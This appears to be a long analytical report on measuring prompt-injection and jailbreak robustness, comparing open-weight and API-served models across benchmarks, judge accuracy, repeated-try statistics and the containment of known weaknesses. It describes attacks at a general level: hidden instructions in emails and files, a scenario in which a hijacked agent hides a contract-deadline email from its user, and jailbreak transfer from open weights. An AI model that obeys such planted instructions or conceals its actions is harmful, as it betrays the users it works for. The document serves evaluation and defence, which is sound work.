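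A Chinese model did better in CAISI's next results. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a simulated office in which agents handled made-up emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI planted attacks in all three, using four malicious tasks. For each model, task and location, it tried 31 publicly available attacks on a practice set, chose the one that worked best, and then measured its ASR on new scenarios. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

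CAISI also used an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more of these attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the US API-served models. This test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, and CAISI calls GLM-5.2 only "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. Even so, a reader who saw only the result for the public attacks might have thought that nobody could hijack GLM-5.2.

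Differences in safeguards also complicate the comparison with the US models. CAISI downloaded the open-weight models GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 and ran them on its own cloud servers without adding system-level safeguards. It tested the US models through cloud APIs with their developers' system-level safeguards switched on, as they are for the public. Every model kept its model-level safeguards.

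This is a reasonable comparison for a company choosing between a US API and self-hosting GLM-5.2 with no extra protection, but it does not show which weights are more robust. Some of the US models' advantage may come from filters, which a self-hoster could also add. The filters may also have made little difference, if they detect requests about dangerous subjects and not instructions hidden in an email. CAISI switched the filters off to measure the US models' capabilities but not to test hijacking, so its results do not show how much the filters contributed. CAISI also warns that tests through Z.ai's own API might give different results.

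The evidence on newer open-weight models is less complete. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) ran a limited set of tests of the offensive cyber abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and did not report results for hijacking.

### The public competition on indirect prompt injection

The competition that CAISI helped to analyse gives a more even comparison, because the organisers asked providers to switch off any filters they normally apply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. Gray Swan hosted the competition, which offered $40,000 in prizes, and hid the models' names from the 464 participants.

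The participants had to hijack an agent and, in nearly every scenario, stop it from revealing what had happened. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email contains the attacker's instructions. The attack succeeds if the assistant marks an important message about a contract deadline as read, leaves it out of the summary, and gives the user no reason to suspect anything. Other scenarios involved agents that write software or operate a computer with a mouse and keyboard.

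Of the 271,588 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. The ASR ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are far lower than Cisco's, but the total includes every failed draft, and an attack that worked but left a visible trace could count as a failure. The rates are much higher when counted by scenario, as participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Participants could also read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers seldom have.

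The open-weight models were DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2, Qwen3 VL 235B and SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to resist prompt injection. They were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT models. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, an API-served model, had the worst result. Its ASR was especially high, at 16.2%, on tasks that involved operating a screen. Three of the four open-weight models were not tested on those tasks because they cannot process images. Without those tasks, Gemini would still have had the highest ASR, but by a much smaller margin.

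After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on every model. This removed some of the unevenness in how hard people had tried to break each one:

| Model | Access | ASR for the repeated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Open-weight | 53% |
| Amazon Nova 1 Premier | API-served | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | API-served | 45% |
| Kimi K2, reasoning off | Open-weight | 35% |
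| Kimi K2, reasoning on | Open-weight | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | API-served | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | API-served | 2.5% |

Qwen, which is open-weight, and Nova, which is not, were almost equally vulnerable. Kimi K2 did better than both of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Turning on reasoning seems to have helped Kimi K2 by 5 points, compared with 45 for Grok. The set of attacks somewhat favoured the strongest models, because it included 276 attacks that had worked on Qwen and 315 on Nova, but only 44 on Claude Opus 4.5.

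Attacks that beat strong models usually worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rarely true. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 had success rates of 44% to 81% on the other models, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen worked on Claude Opus 4.5. This suggests that robust models resist many of the simpler attacks that still work on other models, and that an attack good enough to beat them tends to exploit a weakness that most models share.

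A model's general ability did not explain the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a test of graduate-level science, but their ASRs in the competition were 8.5% and 4.8%. Across all the models, the correlation between science scores and ASR was weak and could easily have been chance. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) concludes that a model's family is a much better guide. Developers can still improve within a family, as the fall from 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 16% for Gemini 3 Pro shows.

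### F5's July 2026 results

F5 Labs' results show that open-weight models can score very differently even when they come from the same developer. In July 2026, F5 Labs gave the API-served Claude Sonnet 5 a CASI score of 93.08, the highest on its leaderboard. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-397B scored 81.13, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 scored 73.80 and GLM-5.2 scored 46.58. Another Qwen3.5 model, with 122 billion parameters, scored 31. The two Qwen models are about 50 points apart, roughly four times the gap between the higher-scoring one and Claude Sonnet 5.

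The same Qwen3.5-122B did very well on ARS, F5's score for resistance to adaptive attacks by AI agents. So did two smaller models in the family:

| Model | ARS | CASI |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 91.04 | 58 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 89.81 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 88.23 | 53 |

All three were in the top ten for ARS. It is odd that models able to resist persistent, adaptive attackers should fail against common jailbreaks and prompt injections. F5 Labs takes this as a reason to check each score separately. Another possibility is that the models resist some agentic attacks because they lack the ability to carry out the attacker's task. They averaged between 16.0% and 29.3% on F5's tests of general ability, and a model that struggles with ordinary tasks may also struggle to steal data over many steps. Limited ability might also explain Gemma's multi-turn result, but F5's published figures are not enough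 to tell in either case.

GLM-5.2's CASI score of 46.58 and CAISI's finding that 31 public attacks never hijacked it can both be right, because the tests differ. CASI covers jailbreaks as well as prompt injection and uses F5's own library of attacks, while CAISI tested an agent with particular tools in an office setting.

The way an attack reaches a model can matter just as much. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's own results for the API-served GPT-5.6 Sol. The model failed on about 0.05% of prompt injections sent directly through chat, but on 3.77% of those hidden in material that an agent processed, a rate about 75 times as high. "Resistance to prompt injection" could therefore mean a nearly perfect result or a noticeable weakness, depending on which test is meant.

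### How far do open weights predict a poor score?

Testing small, old open-weight models can make the difference between open-weight and API-served models look larger than it is. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) planted malicious instructions in the material that models used to write industrial documents, such as safety data sheets and customs records. The attacks succeeded between 83.8% and 89.7% of the time on three open-weight models, 55.8% on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 10.7% on a Claude Sonnet model. The open-weight models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and belonged to older generations. The gap between the two API-served models was also larger than the gap between GPT-4o and any of the open-weight models.

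Claude models, which are API-served, had the best results in the competition, in F5's CASI ranking and in the test by Watson and colleagues. In CAISI's adaptive test, the US API-served models outlasted all the open-weight ones. These results suggest that an open-weight model will score somewhat worse than the best API-served models. There is much less reason to expect it to score worse than an API-served model picked at random, given the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nova 1 Premier and Grok. Because Claude models had all three top results, part of the pattern may reflect one developer's training rather than a general advantage of API-served models.

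Publishing the weights cannot by itself explain the lower scores. A model computes the same probabilities from the same text whether or not its weights are public, and the attackers in Cisco's tests and in the competition could only send text and read the replies. The difference must come from things that often accompany open weights, such as less safety training, smaller size or the absence of a provider's filters. These vary among open-weight models. For instance, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b tied for the lowest single-turn ASR in Cisco's 2025 test and had the second-lowest multi-turn ASR.

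## How far can the scores themselves be trusted?

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Microsoft's Phi-4 both had an ASR of 6.35% in Cisco's single-turn test, but this figure may be less reliable than its two decimal places suggest. The judge may have misread some replies, real attackers may use better attacks, and trying each prompt once doesn't show what would happen on the twentieth attempt. Changing the judge or the attacks has moved some scores by 70 points or more, while the sampling error from Cisco's 1,024 prompts is about 1.5 points.

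### Judges disagree about the same replies

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tried eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open-weight models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time. They scored the replies in three ways. The first was keyword matching, which counted a reply as a successful jailbreak if it contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. The second was a classifier, a model trained to rate replies, which gave each one a risk score. The third was a general language model, Qwen3-30B, with written instructions to check whether each reply refused and how specific and convincing it was.

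| Attack | ASR, keyword matching | ASR, classifier | ASR, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into a less common language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Nested fictional story | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks according to keyword matching and the least successful according to the model judge. The researchers read 50 of one model's replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such a reply as a success because it contains no refusal, even though it doesn't help the attacker.

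Keyword matching was clearly wrong about those replies, but the study cannot show which judge was right in general, because no one had labelled the replies independently. The model judge, Qwen3-30B, may also have been biased, since it wrote the persuasive versions of the requests and later rated persuasion the most successful attack.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compares automated judges with human labels on 596 replies. It reports each judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that were harmful, and its recall, the share of harmful replies that it flagged. These figures imply that people considered about 45% of the replies harmful. A classifier built for the task would have reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 53%, while three general models acting as judges would have reported 36%, 8% and 3% for the same replies. The three general models were small and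 used an untuned prompt, so larger ones may do better, but the range shows why a report should name its judge.

Many testers of agents also ask a model to read the record of what the agent did. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agent hijacking, used GPT-4o-mini for this. In a sample that people had also labelled, GPT-4o-mini missed 24 of 60 successful hijackings, while a majority vote of three models from different companies caught 95% of them. The sample deliberately included extra cases on which the models disagreed, so GPT-4o-mini probably misses a smaller share in ordinary use.

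Voting among judges does not always help. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared four automated judges with human labels for 6,642 replies to jailbreak attempts. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance, and on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. But the sample contained only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the result applies to doubtful cases, not to all replies.

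A judge can even create a difference between two equally vulnerable models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, express the expected result as:

measured ASR = (true ASR × share of successes caught) + ((1 − true ASR) × share of failures wrongly flagged)

Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which attacks on two models each succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. With model A, the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, so the measured attack success rate (ASR) is 46%. With model B, it catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, so the measured ASR is 60%. The judge's error rates could differ in this way if one model has an unusual way of refusing. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude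 2.1 for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models.

Low scores are especially sensitive to false alarms. If a judge wrongly counts 5% of failed attacks as successes, a model that resisted every attack would still have a measured ASR of about 5%. An ASR of 6.35% is therefore hard to interpret without the judge's false-alarm rate.

Some requests used to test models are not clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. The study that published the set had reported success rates of 31% to 52% on all the requests without any jailbreak. Those rates may partly reflect models correctly answering harmless questions.

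### One attempt or many?

Suppose an attack has an ASR of 5% with one try per prompt. If every try has an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one of 20 tries succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)^20 = 64%

Suppose instead that the attack always works on 5% of the prompts and never works on the others. After 20 tries at each prompt, the attacker has still succeeded on only 5% of the prompts. The average ASR is the same in both cases, so a company can't tell from it whether a persistent attacker would succeed on many more prompts.

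Most real cases fall somewhere between these extremes. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each prompt its own chance of success and describe the spread of chances with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. The two middle rows of this table apply their model to made-up spreads that also average 5%:

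| How the chances are spread | 1 try | 20 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has a 5% chance | 5% | 64% | Almost 100% |
| 17% of prompts have a chance below 1% | 5% | 51% | 98% |
| 69% of prompts have a chance below 1% | 5% | 23% | 48% |
| 5% of prompts always succeed, the rest never do | 5% | 5% | 5% |

For a large number of tries, N, their model gives approximately:

ASR after N tries = 1 − C × N^(−α)

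C is a constant, and α depends on how many prompts have a chance of success close to zero. The more there are, the smaller α is and the more slowly the ASR rises with repeated tries. Using 100 tries per prompt, Feng and colleagues predicted the ASR after 1,000 tries with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the attack that works best on one try isn't always the best over many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that made random changes to the text began behind a more elaborate one but overtook it by the fifteenth try.

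A model's settings can change how success rates vary across prompts without changing the average. Chouldechova and colleagues varied the temperature of two Llama 2 models, which controls how random the choice of each token is. The ASR for a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with the temperature. Many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance to a small one, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

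Attackers may not need a jailbreak. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of their 50 harmful requests 100 times, unchanged and at a common default temperature. With one reply per request, all three judges had found no successes. With 100 replies, keyword matching found at least one success for 100% of the requests, the classifier for 80% and the model judge for 50%. One of the researchers read the replies and estimated the share at about 42%, though without a formal definition of success.

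Some of that increase comes from the judges, because more replies give them more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless replies. In one case that Schwinn and colleagues examined, the attack that relied most on repetition had the highest ASR before they corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterward.

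Comparisons can therefore be unfair even if everyone uses the same formula. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported an attack success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack could draw on 392 replies per request, while the older one had a single reply. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

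Nguyen, Menon and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing how many replies each could generate. An attack that rewrites the request beat the nested-story attack by 64% to 32% when it could generate up to 25 replies and the nested-story attack only one. When both could generate up to five, the rewriting attack lost by 16% to 66%. The change also cut the rewriting attack's starting points from five to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

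An attacker can also vary an attack instead of repeating it. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, found that different settings of the same attack succeeded on different prompts. A developer who fixes only the failures from the setting with the highest published ASR may leave failures from other settings in place.

### Old attacks and new ones

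An agent can do well in a test simply because the attacks are familiar. In January 2025, CAISI reported how large this effect can be, using AgentDojo, a public test from ETH Zurich in which agents work with simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tools. The agent ran on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted previously tested attacks much better than the earlier version. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo hijacked the agent 11% of the time.

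CAISI then worked with red teamers (people who attack a system to test it) from the UK's AISI to write new attacks for this model. They used some of the office tasks for practice and kept others back for the final test. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on the tasks they had kept back. The new attacks also worked with the travel, messaging and banking tools, although the red teamers had developed them only for the office tasks.

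Later tests had more mixed results. CAISI's 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 repeated the pattern. None of the selected public attacks worked, but some tailored ones did. In the public competition on indirect prompt injection, hundreds of people could adapt their attacks. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one worked in about a third of the scenarios. These tests used different tasks and counted attempts differently, so their rates don't form a trend. They do suggest that attackers who adapt won't always reach an 81% success rate.

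The three Qwen models have a high ARS but a low CASI score, so a fixed list does not always give the better-looking result. A company also needs to know how hard the adaptive attackers tried, because a low ASR after an afternoon's work is much weaker evidence than the same ASR after a month.

### How large is the margin of error?

Even with a perfect judge and realistic attacks, a test covers only a sample of possible prompts. If the attempts are independent, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

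margin = 1.96 × √(ASR × (1 − ASR) / number of attempts)

For an ASR of 6.35% on 1,024 prompts, the margin of error is 1.5 percentage points, so the range is about 4.9% to 7.8%. GLM-4.5-Air's ASR in the same Cisco test was 7.42%, 1.1 points higher. The margin of error on the difference between two such results is about 2.2 points if the samples are independent, so the gap could easily be chance. Mistral Large 2's ASR of 21.97% is much too far from 6.35% for chance to be a likely explanation.

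The formula fails when no attack succeeds, because it gives a margin of zero. It is better to calculate how high the true rate could be before 30 failures in a row became very unlikely. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − *p*)^30, which falls to 5% when *p* is 9.5%. Zero successes in 30 attempts is therefore compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so a claim that the rate is below 1% requires about 300 attempts without a success.

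Small samples are common when each attempt requires running a whole agent. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues repeated 25 attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 in a different agent program, and 28% succeeded. The 95% interval they published runs from 14% to 48%, which shows that the 28% is only a rough estimate.

Repeated attempts can make a sample look larger than it is. Suppose testers try 50 prompts 20 times each and get an ASR of 5%. If all 1,000 attempts are independent, the margin of error is 1.4 percentage points. But if each prompt either always succeeds or never does, the repeats add no information, and the margin for 50 prompts is about 6 points. The true margin depends on how much the chance of success varies between prompts, which also determines how much an attacker gains by retrying.

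### When the set-up produces the score

The lowest attack success rate (ASR) in INFUSE has little to do with robustness. The benchmark has 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs and setting up software, and 56 attacks that plant instructions in files and other material an agent reads. Across 19 models, the ASR averaged 19.6% and ranged from 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview.

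The testers capped the cost of each run, typically at $1.50, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often reached the cap before finishing. An agent that stops early may never act on the planted instructions, and the test then counts the attack as a failure. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues warn that the 3.2% "should not be read as robustness". Their other measure, an automatic check for traces such as stolen files or changed passwords, gave the same model an ASR of 11.4%. Six of the 19 models did better on that measure. The check also has errors, because an agent's ordinary work can leave a trace that looks like an attack.

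The agent program also affects the result. INFUSE used a simple one that lets the model run any command. The researchers repeated 456 of its successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents, with the same models and tasks. Only 102, or 22%, worked again. Some of the others might also have failed if repeated in the original program, so the change of program may not explain the whole drop. Still, INFUSE's rates may not apply to a company that uses one of the commercial agents.

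Even an innocuous change to the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, can change the model's score. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the attacks the same and changed only the system prompt, assigning personality traits such as being conscientious or outgoing without mentioning safety. For one attack on Llama 2 7B, the ASR rose from 2% to 58%. For a different attack on Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 54% to as low as 2%.

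At least one personality prompt raised the ASR in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. With five prompts to choose from, at least one would often come out higher by chance, so the size of the largest changes is better evidence. No personality was reliably safe. The conscientious one raised Llama 2 7B's ASR by 56 points for one attack, 4 for another and none for the third. The seven models were all small, older and open-weight, so newer models may be more stable. But Grok's ASR fell by 45 points in Cisco's results when reasoning was switched on, which suggests that settings still matter for some newer models.

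### Does a robustness score partly measure ability?

A more capable model may be better at recognising attacks, which would lower its attack success rate (ASR), but also better at carrying out the attacker's task, which would raise it. A robustness score could therefore partly measure general ability, and it isn't obvious whether greater ability would improve or worsen the score.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues compared the ASRs of 16 models with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The correlation was −0.28, so more capable models tended to have slightly lower ASRs. If that figure were exact, ability would account for about 8% of the variation in ASR. But with only 16 models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.68 to 0.25, so the true correlation could be fairly strong and negative, absent or slightly positive. In the public competition, science scores were also only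 weakly linked to ASR. Neither result supports the claim that these tests mainly measure general ability, but a modest overlap remains possible.

The two opposing effects may also partly cancel out. INFUSE's two measures give some idea of how. The model judge counts an agent as hijacked if it starts to follow the attacker, whereas the automatic check looks for the results. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the judge's ASR was 16.8% and the check's was 7.5%. For GPT-5, they were 26.3% and 25.8%. This suggests that the older model often started the attacker's task without completing it, while GPT-5 usually completed it. GPT-5 also finished the user's own task in 94% of attacked runs, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

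A low ASR on the automatic check can thus reflect the model's incompetence. Testers could detect this by asking the model directly, in a safe environment, to do what the attacker wants. If it can't do the task even when its own user asks, its failure to do it for an attacker isn't evidence that it resists attacks.

### What a score report should disclose

A report first has to identify the exact version of the model that the testers attacked, its settings and system prompt, any filters, and, for an agent, the program and tools. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues also recommend reporting the tasks and the limits on each run. If the model will be used with a system prompt other than the default, results from several prompts are more informative than a result from the default alone.

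The report should list the attackers' goals and explain what counts as success. It should state whether the attack success rate (ASR) is a share of attempts or of goals, how many tries each goal received, and when the attackers stopped. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues suggest showing how the ASR rises with the number of tries and, for comparison, sending the same requests without a jailbreak the same number of times. For adaptive attacks, readers also need to know how much time, computing power and access the attackers had.

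Separate results for each goal and attack are useful because an average can hide the results that matter. In CAISI's AgentDojo test, the average over five malicious tasks was 57%, but the agent often downloaded and ran a malicious program and seldom stole and deleted the user's files. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), adds that two attacks with similar attack success rates may exploit different weaknesses and so require different defences.

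Reports should show how accurate the judge is. Gao recommends checking it against human labels on some of the same data, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend doing this separately for each model and attack. Reports should also give the number of independent prompts and a margin of error for every attack success rate (ASR).

With these details, a reader can find problems that the headline figure doesn't show. Suppose a report gives a success rate of 7% on the first try (14 of 200 goals, with a 95% interval of 4% to 11%) and 31% within 20 tries (62 goals). Suppose also that the judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attempts as successes. If all 20 tries at a goal fail, such a judge still has an 18% chance of reporting a success, so a large part of the 31% could be false alarms.

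If the testers saved the replies, someone could find out by reading the 62 that the judge flagged. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that such problems are often impossible to correct afterwards unless the testers kept very detailed records. The researchers ran their own experiments because the existing records were not enough for their case study. Testers could keep harmful replies and let outside reviewers check a sample, since publishing them in full would be unwise.

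## Why is a known weakness harder to contain once the weights are public?

Suppose a researcher finds a template, a passage of text with a gap where any request can be inserted, that gets a model to comply with most requests it should refuse. The researcher reports it privately to the developer.

When a model is served through an API, the provider can search its records for earlier uses of the attack template, filter it out, and close the accounts of people who keep trying it. Attackers can reword the template to get past the filter, but the provider can see their attempts. It can then retrain the model, or withdraw it if the problem is bad enough. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) that it found critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to mitigate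 them.

The developer of an open-weight model can also retrain it and publish a new version, but cannot change the copies people have already downloaded. AISI lists withdrawing the model among the options that developers permanently lose when they publish the weights. In the table, an operator is anyone who runs a copy, for themselves or for customers.

| Response | API-served model | Open-weight model |
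|---|---|---|
| Detect attempts | The provider can monitor all traffic | Each operator can monitor only its own copy |
| Add a filter | The provider adds it for every customer | Each operator has to add it |
| Ban an attacker | The provider closes the account | A host can close an account, but the attacker can use another host or download the model |
| Retrain | The provider replaces the model for everyone | The developer publishes a new version, and each operator decides whether to switch |
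| Withdraw | The provider switches the model off | The developer can take down its own download page, but existing copies keep working |

An operator who hears about the template can therefore protect its own users about as quickly as an API provider could. But a small firm may never hear about it, and nobody can filter or monitor the copy on an attacker's machine.

Withdrawing a model may work somewhat better than the table suggests. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that most people get a model from a large download site or run it on a big cloud company's servers, and that a government could order both to stop offering it. He compares this to gun control, which can be useful without disarming every criminal. His argument concerns models that fail a safety review, and he accepts that US law would not easily reach offshore companies.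 Such an order could make a flawed model much less common, but it would not fix any copy still running.

### How long do old versions stay in use?

People keep downloading old versions after newer ones appear. AI World reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, which came out in 2024, were downloaded more than 500 million times in 2025. The figure seems to exclude downloads made more than a year after each release.

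The download figure also doesn't mean that 500 million copies are running. The data come from Hugging Face, the main site for publishing models. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* explains that the site counts requests for certain files, including those from automated systems. A company whose test system fetches the same model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while one that downloaded it once and still uses it adds only one. Totals also depend heavily on what people count. Cisco put the downloads of leading US, Chinese and European models at about 400 million as of August 2025, which is fewer than AI World's figure for the two Llama releases alone.

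It would be more useful to know how many operators switch after a developer announces a problem, but none of these figures measures that. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (2026), which studied how software projects change the models they rely on, provides some evidence on why operators might be slow. It recommends that download sites publish machine-readable information about dependencies and about when developers plan to stop supporting a model. It also suggests that software developers keep a register of the models they use and what each one does. A company without such a register could read the announcement about the template and not realise that one of its products contains the affected version.

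### Do modified versions inherit the weakness?

Many downloaded models are fine-tuned versions of other models. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 109,211 models on Hugging Face and found that 98,436 of them, about 90%, descended from 161 base models. A weakness in one popular base model could reach thousands of descendants if fine-tuning doesn't remove it. Jailbreaks don't matter for some of these families, however, because they are built on older language models that nobody chats with.

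In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether attacks developed on a public base model also work on models fine-tuned from it. They fine-tuned eight open-weight chat models on five ordinary tasks each, such as programming and school mathematics. They then simulated an attacker who has the base model but cannot send messages to the fine-tuned version under attack. Using only the base model and fine-tuned versions they had made themselves, they developed attacks for 100 harmful requests, then tried them on a fine-tuned version they had held out.

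These attacks worked on the descendants 62.6% to 89.0% of the time, depending on the base model. Further training with human feedback, which developers use to make models more helpful and less harmful, reduced the rate somewhat, to between 54% and 76% for one of the five tasks. Compressing the weights to save memory made little difference. Adding examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data also had a limited effect, as the attacks still worked 52% to 75% of the time across the four model families in which Tan and colleagues tried it.

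Attacks developed on an unrelated base model also often worked more than 60% of the time, so inheritance doesn't explain all of this success. Descent still matters, because these attacks usually did worse than those developed on the descendant's own base. But a company that fine-tunes a different model from the one an attacker studied is still at risk. The models tested were fairly old and small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

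Tan and colleagues propose a defence for companies that fine-tune open-weight models. Before fine-tuning, the company secretly rearranges and rescales the base model's weights in a way that leaves its answers unchanged. In their tests, this cut the success rate of attacks on Llama 3 8B descendants from 75.8% to 28.0%, with similar drops in three other model families. The size of the effect is surprising because the public and rearranged models give identical answers before fine-tuning, so an attack that works on one must also work on the other. The protection can only come from fine-tuning changing the rearranged model differently, and it would be worth testing the defence with other fine-tuning methods before relying on it.

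Descendants can also acquire weaknesses that the original didn't have. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) points out that organisations reuse other people's fine-tuned models without repeating the original safety training. It proposes a patch that an organisation can add to such a model without retraining it or knowing exactly how the supplier made it. The patch would let someone other than the developer repair an old descendant, though each organisation would still have to find it, apply it and test the result.

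A newer version from the same developer may not remove the problem either. *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) found that models in the same family tended to fail in similar ways, both for the API-served GPT and Gemini models and for Llama 2. Llama 3 8B was more vulnerable than the Llama 2 models, so an operator who upgraded could have ended up worse off.

### What does an attacker gain from having the weights?

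An attacker who has the weights can practise in private. Attempts on a model served through an API cost money, leave records and may get the account closed, while attempts on a downloaded copy need only computing time and no one else sees them. The attacker can fail thousands of times and then send a company's agent one email that has already worked on the same model, so the company's monitoring system has only one chance to detect the attack. The email may not work as well on the company's agent, since the company's filters and system prompt will differ from the attacker's.

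The weights also make the search more efficient. A black-box attacker, who can only send messages, learns from a refusal that the attempt failed and perhaps a little about why. A white-box attacker can see the model's internal calculations and use them to work out how a small change to the input would shift the probability of a refusal, and so which changes are worth making. This is roughly like guessing a number when someone says "higher" or "lower" instead of only "wrong". Xu and colleagues credit this kind of feedback with making such searches efficient.

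Tan and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much it helps an attacker to have a model's exact weights. When they ran an older white-box method directly on the fine-tuned models, the attacks worked 50% of the time, averaged over the eight families. When they developed the attacks on the public base models and transferred them to the fine-tuned ones, the average fell to 22%. By that measure, keeping its fine-tuned weights private gives a company real protection. But Tan and colleagues' newer method, which doesn't use the private weights, did better than the older method did with full access.

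Only six of the 34 jailbreak methods that Xu and colleagues catalogue need full (white-box) access to the target model. Most need only the ability to send text and read the reply, and Xu and colleagues consider these the more practical threat because they take fewer resources and are easier to automate. Publishing the weights gives attackers additional methods and lets them use every method in private.

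### Do attacks carry over to other models?

An attack found on an open-weight model may also work on models served through an API, which researchers call transfer. When it does, publishing the weights creates a risk for people who have never used an open-weight model. Measured transfer rates vary widely.

*Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) developed jailbreaks on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-8B and tried the successful ones on two API-served models. They worked 64.0% of the time on OpenAI's o4-mini and 71.3% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Jailbreaks from an older white-box method worked 2.0% and 2.7% of the time in the same test. That method tends to produce odd strings of characters that suit one particular model, which may be why its jailbreaks rarely worked on the others. Both target models date from 2025,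 so current models may be more resistant.

*JailBound* (2026) found a clearer difference between developers when it tested attacks developed on Qwen2.5-14B against many other models. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI were the least affected, Gemini models were in between, and several open-weight families were the most affected. On average, 49% of the attacks still worked on Qwen3.5-4B, which is from a later generation of the Qwen family, so the newer generation had not made them obsolete.

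Whether an attack transfers also depends on the model it was developed on. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) moved attacks between open-weight models and found that those developed on weaker models often failed on the largest one. It recommends using large open-weight models as the source when testing how widely attacks transfer. It also reports that attacks developed on one open-weight model transferred at high rates to API-served models.

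Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that an attack developed on one model is more likely to work on another if it works strongly on the first and the two models represent text internally in similar ways. They also made the models more similar by training the first on the second's answers to harmless questions. An API provider would have trouble stopping this with a filter for harmful requests, because none of the questions is harmful. Keeping weights private therefore doesn't fully prevent attackers from practising on a similar model.

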